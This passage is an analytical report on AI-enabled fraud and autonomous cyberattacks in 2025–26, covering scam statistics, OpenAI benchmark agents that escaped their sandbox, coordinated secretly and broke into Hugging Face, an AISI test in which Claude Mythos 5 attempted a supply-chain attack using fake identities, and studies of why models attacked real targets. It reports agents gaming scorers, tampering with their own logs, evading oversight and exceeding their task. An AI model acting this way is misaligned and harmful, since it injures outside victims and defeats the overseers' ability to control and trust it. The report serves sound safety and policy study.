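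Ethical precautions can bias results in either direction. TU Braunschweig warned its staff about a phishing exercise a week before the first email, which probably lowered the click rate. Staff could not opt out of the exercise, which was part of mandatory security training, but the researchers analysed the clicks anonymously. Gressel and colleagues limited their experiment to seven days, partly to prevent emotional attachment, while a real romance scam can last for months. But their volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can ignore the first message, and most presumably do.

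None of the experiments tested the leading models of late 2026 on human subjects, so an agent built on one of those models could have a higher success rate than those measured.

### AI in real fraud

In its first separate count of AI-related fraud, the FBI recorded $893 million in losses for 2025 from 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints that year and 4 per cent of the losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams account for $632 million of the total and that the FBI thinks the true numbers could be higher. This is plausible because many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI, though some who blame AI may be wrong.

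This total provides very little information about agents. The uses of AI that the FBI describes include fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A criminal can make all of these with AI and still run the fraud by hand. In 2024, a finance worker at the British engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with a faked chief financial officer. The call used AI-generated content, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that an agent planned or ran the fraud.

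From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam-compound insiders about the use of AI there, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers mainly used it to translate, polish and draft messages, copying the text back and forth by hand. Some compounds were running small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. There were also reports of models automating first contact, but none of an agent running the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam.

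Besides the extortion campaign, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and do remote jobs at large American companies. The workers themselves held the jobs and collected the wages, but some of them apparently couldn't write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude.

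Estimates of AI fraud depend heavily on whether they include scams in which people used a chatbot or only those that AI agents ran. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one participant who believes that AI financial scams already exceed $20 billion a year. That could well be true if it includes any scam in which somebody used a chatbot. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years, or almost $19 billion a year, and chatbots are now routine in the scam industry. The public evidence doesn't come close to supporting the $20 billion figure if it includes only scams that agents ran.

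Help Net Security's *ScamAgent shows how AI could power the next wave of scam calls* notes that people still make most scam calls, although the tools to automate them exist. The evidence so far shows that agents can research targets, write to them, talk to them and keep up a false identity for a week. No public case shows agents combining these abilities, with little human help, in a fraud large enough to disrupt a country or a sector.

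### Accounts, payments and wary victims

Even if agents handled all the conversation in a scam, they would still need ways to reach victims and collect money from them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure, slow responses and unconvincing personas as remaining constraints on fraud by agents. The week-long experiment suggests that personas are no longer much of an obstacle in text. Getting accounts is a modest obstacle, since compound workers could get a social media profile set up with purchased identity papers for $70 to $100. A scam that takes tens of thousands of dollars from one victim easily covers that, but it would be expensive to keep replacing banned accounts for a fleet of agents.

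Payment is a harder problem for the fraudsters. One of the volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired physician aged 85, told them that real scammers had recently convinced him to pay, but his bank declined the transaction. Banks miss many such payments and also block legitimate ones, so they are far from a complete defence. But a more persuasive agent isn't automatically better at passing the bank's checks.

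Criminals seem reluctant to automate this stage. In all the interviews Gressel and colleagues conducted, insiders said senior specialists took over when it was time to extract the money. They considered this stage, along with the fake investment platforms and the laundering, too critical to automate.

The North Korean job fraud also needed people in the United States, because although a model can pass a coding test, someone still has to receive the employer's laptop. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the employers' laptops running in her home, so that the workers appeared to be in the United States, and handled their pay.

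Cheap labour could still raise the total. Suppose agents took over all the conversation work in the Myanmar division, which occupied 87 per cent of its staff, and the bosses retrained everyone for the remaining 13 per cent. The same workforce could then handle up to about 7.7 times as many victims (1 ÷ 0.13). This is a generous upper limit, because it assumes that every worker could learn the senior roles and that there would be enough victims, accounts and laundering channels. It also assumes that people would still carry out the final stage. If agents could do that too, the size of the workforce would no longer limit the number of victims.

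A syndicate might use agents to replace most of its workers rather than to increase its output. It would then no longer need a large compound that police could raid, which would be a considerable advantage even if agents were no more persuasive than people. Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on the compounds to speed up automation.

People may also become more careful. In the voice study, participants recognised human callers as human only 24 to 46 per cent of the time, which suggests that many had become suspicious of callers in general. At TU Braunschweig, click rates fell from 5.3 and 7.0 per cent in two generic phishing exercises in 2024 to about 4 per cent in the later study. The university's training may have helped, although the researchers note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

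Even wary people are easier to deceive when they have a reason to want a message to be real. *Scam GPT*, a Data & Society report that Bruce Schneier quotes in *Use of Generative AI in Scams* (2025), points out that scams using generative AI exploit social vulnerabilities, whether short-term, like travel, or lasting, like insecure work. A false job offer, for example, is more tempting to someone who has just lost a job. Human fraudsters have limited time and must guess who is in that position, but an operator with many AI agents could write to everyone and continue only with the people who answer.

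## Attacks that no person ordered

In every intrusion and fraud described so far, a person wanted the harm, even when agents did most of the work. In July 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations and people that nobody had told them to attack. This happened first at OpenAI and about two weeks later at AISI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an exploit benchmark. The instructions told each agent to retrieve its flag using only the software flaw it had been given, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

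OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. A sandbox was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

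Many agents installed software through the same internal service, which was a weak point in the sandbox. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed signs of other agents in the service and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR describes a fairly elaborate organisation, in which one agent with a large budget gave out hundreds of assignments and others passed parts of them on. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

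Agents reached the public internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared service. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. The next morning, an agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the servers. They went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access in several of the company's server clusters in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

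According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. On the way, they used a customer's account at an unnamed storage service and broke into a program someone was running on Modal, a cloud company.

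Most of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents had stolen data and credentials, but neither OpenAI nor METR describes any attempt to shut down Hugging Face's services. One agent had obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers, and its written reasoning shows that it held back because of the ethical risk.

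### Early alerts and late detection

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In May, agents in training started leaving one another notes in the shared service, and an internal team noticed some of that activity around the end of the month. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then agents had administrator credentials for the service. Their activity overwhelmed it on 4 July, and responders discovered the break-in the next day. They replaced the service, blocked the known flaw and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

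Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert went off because agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Staff going through the agents' files on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. This was nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

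OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of many more of its agents, and it calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it, and in June the team knew which evaluation the traffic came from and let it continue.

### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

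An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, and training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run for the research model and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common as the run went on.

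OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of the first messages, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed that the scorer would check how each flag was obtained and reject those obtained improperly. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to get past this check. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received perfect scores without the break-in.

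The two accounts are compatible. METR examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work. It also tried to identify each agent's main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and getting solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The ranking of the two motives is uncertain because another AI system sorted the agents and METR did not have time to check its work in detail.

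Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). METR's search found three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening to a human, but none that did. Some agents tampered with records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

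### How far the investigation reached

METR's team spent six days on site. Its agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records it read came from 7 July or later. The team did not investigate the activity in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. It also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut the model down.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but admits that it knew it risked discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting the report.

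A more serious limitation is that people could not read all the evidence. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made errors, and their analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents under study. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading.

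The break-in is beyond reasonable doubt, since Hugging Face detected it independently and found traces leading to OpenAI. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, because METR checked its records against random samples of messages. The evidence for METR's account of the agents' motives is weaker, because it consists of the agents' written reasoning, which can differ from their actual reasoning, and an AI system's interpretation of what they wrote.

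### The incident at the UK institute

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, as they had been at OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. The agents could therefore reach outsiders without breaking out of a sandbox.

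In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 (21 per cent) for Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run out of 35, and the other five models had none in 44.

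In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused the code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that others rely on, as in NotPetya. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful programs. One agent left public instructions for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

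AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the attack, though the activity had begun three days earlier. It found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

The agents were trying to complete a difficult challenge, which AISI had made harder by mistake. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within the intended scope, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well.

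It is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real". But the agent seems to have decided that the developers it found there were part of the test.

### Telling the agent that its target was real

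In October AISI published an experiment on that question. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for a long time has to replace its history with a summary now and then. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made such a summary of the original record as it stood just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary in a simulation that could not affect anyone.

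The added facts did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 statements in the summary. But when the researchers stopped to ask it about the situation, it needed only about four statements to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would cause real harm.

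An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Mythos 5 could therefore change course, but information about who would suffer did not make it do so. People also have to foresee an attack to prohibit it, and AISI had not foreseen this one.

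Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, supported the view that the target was simulated. If carelessness alone had caused the errors, some should have supported the opposite view. But the researchers know little about how the companies trained these models, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

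### Eight models in simulated tests

The same researchers tested whether this behaviour was limited to one incident by creating 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had a cybersecurity challenge, a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
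|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because, in 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. An agent that thinks nothing is real may act more recklessly than it would on the open internet, so 32 per cent could be an overestimate. The attacks were still outside its assigned task. Models also dismiss real targets as simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July, so believing that a target is simulated does little to excuse an attack.

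The low rates for Anthropic's newer models could be misleading in the opposite direction. These models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer models may have better values or be better at recognising tests, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The models also differed in why they stopped. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and both of OpenAI's newer models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past those obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6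 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra.

### Other companies' incidents

Anthropic has found four earlier cases in which Claude gained access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as severe. This is some evidence that such attacks have been rare at Anthropic, but four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents in them probably had no opportunity to attack an outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

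In all four of Anthropic's cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Each case involved only one copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, agents knew they were dealing with a real company and organised to break into it.

### Did nobody order these attacks?

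The word "unordered" can be misleading, because people did much to make these attacks possible. They told the agents to hack something, switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks and, at OpenAI, trained the main model to be persistent. If initiating an attack means making the choice without which it would not have happened, then OpenAI initiated the attack on Hugging Face by deciding to run ExploitGym.

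That reading is too broad, because it would also count the benchmark's makers as initiators. The initiator is whoever chose to attack the particular victim, and in the Hugging Face case only agents made that choice. A company that hires a security tester to break into its own network has not ordered a break-in at the firm next door, even if it gave the tester an impossible job and ignored early signs of trouble. It may well be negligent, though. The decision in June to let the evaluation continue also counts as negligence, because staff tolerated behaviour they did not fully understand, but no one approved an attack on another company.

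In METR's sample of 100 agents, 25 had joined the attack at least partly because another agent had given them an assignment or because of an agreed division of labour. An agent could therefore be following another agent's instructions even though no person had ordered the attack.

AISI's runs with faulty prompts are harder to classify. A person who tells an agent, even by accident, that it can't finish without leaving the permitted area has come fairly close to ordering it to leave. But the prompt contained no instruction to deceive a software maintainer, and agents also attacked in runs without the fault. In Anthropic's four cases, people ordered attacks on targets they believed were simulated, and the agents attacked real ones. Some of these cases look more like misdirected orders than unordered attacks.

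It is fair to call the attack on Hugging Face and the attempted attack on the open-source project "unordered", but in both cases the agents attacked to complete a task that people had set.

### Artefacts of testing?

All of these incidents happened in tests or training, so they may be products of artificial conditions. Few customers remove an agent's safeguards and then ask it to spend days trying to hack a target that cannot be hacked. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in its four cases unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

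OpenAI has some experimental evidence for this view. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products instead of the lighter setup it uses to evaluate research models. Separately, OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it examined from the incident.

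OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Its report attributes the hundredfold drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. It also omits the rates before and after the drop, which are needed to judge the remaining risk. If 30 per cent of agents had compromised outside systems in the tests, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.3 per cent, or 30 in every 10,000 agents given similar tasks. Ordinary tasks would presumably provoke fewer attacks, but OpenAI's customers run far more agents than its researchers do. The damage might fall by more than the attack rate, because fewer attackers would find it harder to work together.

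Even if the reduction is as large as OpenAI reports, it applies only where the production setup is in place. Developers and institutes test their most capable models without that setup, and a test can still reach real systems, as it did with Hugging Face's servers.

There is also evidence that agents can start hacking when their task doesn't involve hacking. On 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on documents stored online, but the agent had no internet access. After a long search for another solution, it tried to break into the shared software service to get the documents, and failed. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but missing files and broken links are also common in ordinary office work.

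## Whether the capabilities add up to society-scale harm

Agents have broken into real organisations both with and without orders, but none of the known cases disrupted a country or a sector. People who expect that to change usually rely on five premises:

- Agents can breach real systems as well as test networks.
- One operator can run many copies, which makes attacks cheap and allows them to happen at the same time.
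- The ability will spread beyond the few companies that have it now.
- Enough important targets are weak.
- Defenders can't respond in time.

If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent. Even if each 80 per cent is right, the chance of society-scale harm is probably higher than that. The premises aren't independent, because a more capable model would make several of them more likely at once. Some attacks also don't need all five. For example, a single agent that gained control of a product as widespread as CrowdStrike's could do enormous damage without any copies of itself.

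### Breaking in and making copies

Agents can breach real systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face. But disrupting the service a system provides takes more than getting into it. Someone who wants to stop a water plant has to learn how that plant works and how its staff would react, and usually can't rehearse the attack. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that such agents could be catastrophic, but they call this final stage of an attack the weakest link. Models have improved a great deal since then, and one has completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, but no agent is known to have sabotaged a real plant.

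Running many copies of an agent is cheap. A median run on AISI's Zero Energy range costs $168, so 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, less than half the ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) imagines an operator whose agents attack tens of thousands of targets during the operator's lunch. Defenders have to wait for budgets and approvals to keep up with an attacker who needs only computing power.

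When 10,000 copies of one agent attack, their chances of success are linked. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working. If the outcome depends on each target separately, 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 break-ins. If it depends on whether one shared technique works, there is a 99 per cent chance of no break-ins and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000. The average is the same, but the second case is much more likely to cause society-scale harm. It also gives defenders a better chance of stopping every attempt with one repair.

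### Who gets the ability and what they can attack

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months in most hacking tests. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* reports that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos results with smaller, cheaper models. Dubber and Lazar point to the Shadow Brokers, who leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency that spread quickly to other attackers. Software is far easier to copy than the material for a nuclear weapon.

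Defenders also gain this ability, though, and often get it first. If criminals can download a model in six months, better models will already have searched the software they attack for flaws, although this protects only those who install the fixes. Reproducing a published result is also easier than finding it first, because the researchers know what they are looking for.

Many important organisations install software fixes slowly. Ellis describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, released in 2001, because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) distinguishes phones and web browsers, which are easy to fix, from connected cars and electrical transformers, which may not get fixes quickly enough. Old banking and airline systems are also connected to networks.

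*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes critical infrastructure in the United States as complex, varied and numerous systems that are difficult to defend well. Their variety also makes them difficult to attack all at once, because a flaw in one town's water controls may not exist in the next town's. Agents weaken this protection because, unlike a simple worm, they can adapt to each target.

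Weak targets also tend to be small. An attacker would have to disable many town waterworks to disrupt a country, and the largest banks and cloud companies can afford much better security. Change Healthcare is an exception, because a single attack on it had nationwide effects.

### Time to respond

Researchers who find a software flaw usually keep it secret until the maintainers have prepared a fix. This secrecy, called an embargo, works only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before the fix was public, though he had only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. Another programmer, Simon Willison, says that discovery at this speed appears incompatible with existing embargoes on open-source software.

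Defenders can also use agents to write and check repairs. They can disconnect a system within minutes, before they understand the attack. Disconnecting it may stop a theft, but it also interrupts the service, as Colonial Pipeline's shutdown did. Defenders of essential services therefore have to act quickly enough to avoid a shutdown, which is harder than acting in time to protect the data.

### The offence-defence balance

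The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war, where scholars ask whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Lohn collected nine arguments for an advantage on each side of cyber conflict. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can build them to recover from damage. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they need only one success. Defenders also have more bureaucracy, and many share the same weaknesses.

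Lohn found that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so the question has no single answer. It is also hard to answer because people use "balance" to mean different things, including the cost of attack compared with defence, the amount of damage, the leverage a threat gives, and the inconvenience to users of measures such as having to remember thirty passwords.

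AI could make the average attack less successful by helping defenders remove common flaws, and still make the worst attacks more damaging. The worst attacks matter more than the average one for society-scale harm.

### The sceptics of 2025

Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* collected the views of several sceptics soon after Anthropic disclosed the 2025 extortion campaign. John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that cyberattacks had never done very much damage by world standards. NotPetya, possibly the costliest, did $10 billion of damage, and other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. He also thought that attacking critical infrastructure required very high ability, because it involves diverse tasks and long stretches of independent work in unfamiliar environments. An AI that could get into the most secure systems would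 be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Transformer that he wasn't worried. He said the results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own were "not zero, but they're not great". He expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, because both sides can find flaws but defenders repair the ones they find. However, he called the period before then "kind of scary".

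Events in 2026 made some of the doubts about ability outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra met Schneier's test, whether someone could simply tell an AI to break into a network, in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. Juraj Jánošík of the security company ESET had said that AI was far from acting on its own without a human to give it a purpose. People set the original task for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents chose that target themselves. Halstead's comment about the most secure systems has held up better, since Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets.

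The argument from past damage also still holds, but it is weaker than it was. Even the $6.3 billion Binance theft cost less than NotPetya, and AI's part in it is doubtful. However, the record of past damage comes from years when every large attack needed skilled people, so it is a poor guide to attacks once agents can do that work. In the Transformer article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz said that nobody has data on a technology this new, so people might feel safer than they are. The lack of data is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

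Schneier's view of the present has changed more than his view of the long run. In an April 2026 essay on Mythos for Schneier on Security, he rejected the idea that AI hacking would create a permanent asymmetry between attackers and defenders, and predicted that the defence would win "eventually, probably", perhaps after "a few years of constant hacks". In an August talk, published as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), he called AIs that hack systems on their own "potentially the most destabilizing" kind of AI hacking.

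By November, Schneier was also struck by how many software flaws people were finding with AI. His *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) quotes a social media comment that 3 per cent of all "critical" software flaws on record had come to light in the previous month, and adds: "It is a new world out there." Finding a flaw doesn't mean anyone has used it to break in, and software becomes safer each time its owner repairs one. But if people find flaws faster than owners can repair them, attackers will have more known flaws to choose from.

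Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general reason for calm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that powerful technologies change society slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt them, and that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email filters that catch phishing. They also expected AI to help defenders find flaws. Their account of adoption is reasonable for organisations such as hospitals, but criminals can try a new model without anyone's approval. Slow adoption by defenders could therefore make the next few years more dangerous, even if defenders benefit in the end.

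### Forecasts of more dangerous agents

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter for organisations in industry and government to sign, predicts that attacks using AI will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. It lists hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure among the services at risk. The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an ongoing incident, and governments to pay to protect essential services that can't afford protection. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also asks governments to treat AI's cyber abilities as an urgent national security risk.

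The letter describes the weaknesses convincingly but doesn't estimate the likely damage. OpenAI also sells some of the tools it urges defenders to use. That doesn't make its warning wrong, but the letter by itself adds little evidence about the scale of harm.

Some researchers have described a more independent kind of attacker, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA could run a complete operation against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human supervision. It would need to be at least as capable as a criminal group with ten experienced hackers, several months and up to $1 million for one operation. It would also have to obtain its own computers and money, coordinate its copies and avoid being shut down.

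These researchers suggest 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs will become feasible. They extrapolate from earlier estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months in software engineering and every eight months in hacking. At the hacking rate, task length would double three to six times between the start of 2026 and those dates. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the same growth would take 14 to 28 months, so HACCAs would become feasible between early 2027 and spring 2028.

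This calculation is crude and covers only part of what a HACCA needs. The tests behind it measure skill at hacking and programming, but they don't show whether an agent could pay for its computers or survive a determined effort to remove it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's own systems, and Irregular saw little recent progress in stealth. An agent could therefore have the hacking skill of a HACCA well before it could sustain itself. But a criminal group could supply the computers and money and leave the hacking to agents, so society-scale harm might be possible before a true HACCA exists.

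Dubber and Lazar concentrate on agents built by states. Criminals usually want money, but a government may want the ability to cut off another country's electricity, fuel or water as a threat. It could also build an agent to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition will push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly. If people then lost control of an agent that had copied itself to many places, they might never be sure they had removed every copy.

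Researchers who warn of society-scale harm reject the claim that autonomous agents are too fragile to cause it, arguing that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt. They also dispute that defenders would notice a large model copying itself, since several past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes were not detected in time. They doubt that a ban would work because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to verify.

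The first two replies are not enough to support Dubber and Lazar's argument. The worms show that simple code can spread widely, but not that a more intelligent attacker would do far more damage. A stolen database can sit unnoticed on a disk, but a large model needs powerful computers to run, and their owners may notice the extra load. Dubber and Lazar admit that running a model across distant machines could make it slow and easier to detect, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent of this kind.

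### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, so a serious flaw in it could affect a large part of the internet. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and they remained unfixed. In 2026 another team developed working exploits, with the help of AI, for two flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21 October.

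Some attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell before it was patched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Banks in Japan went offline anyway, presumably as a precaution, so people lost access to their services.

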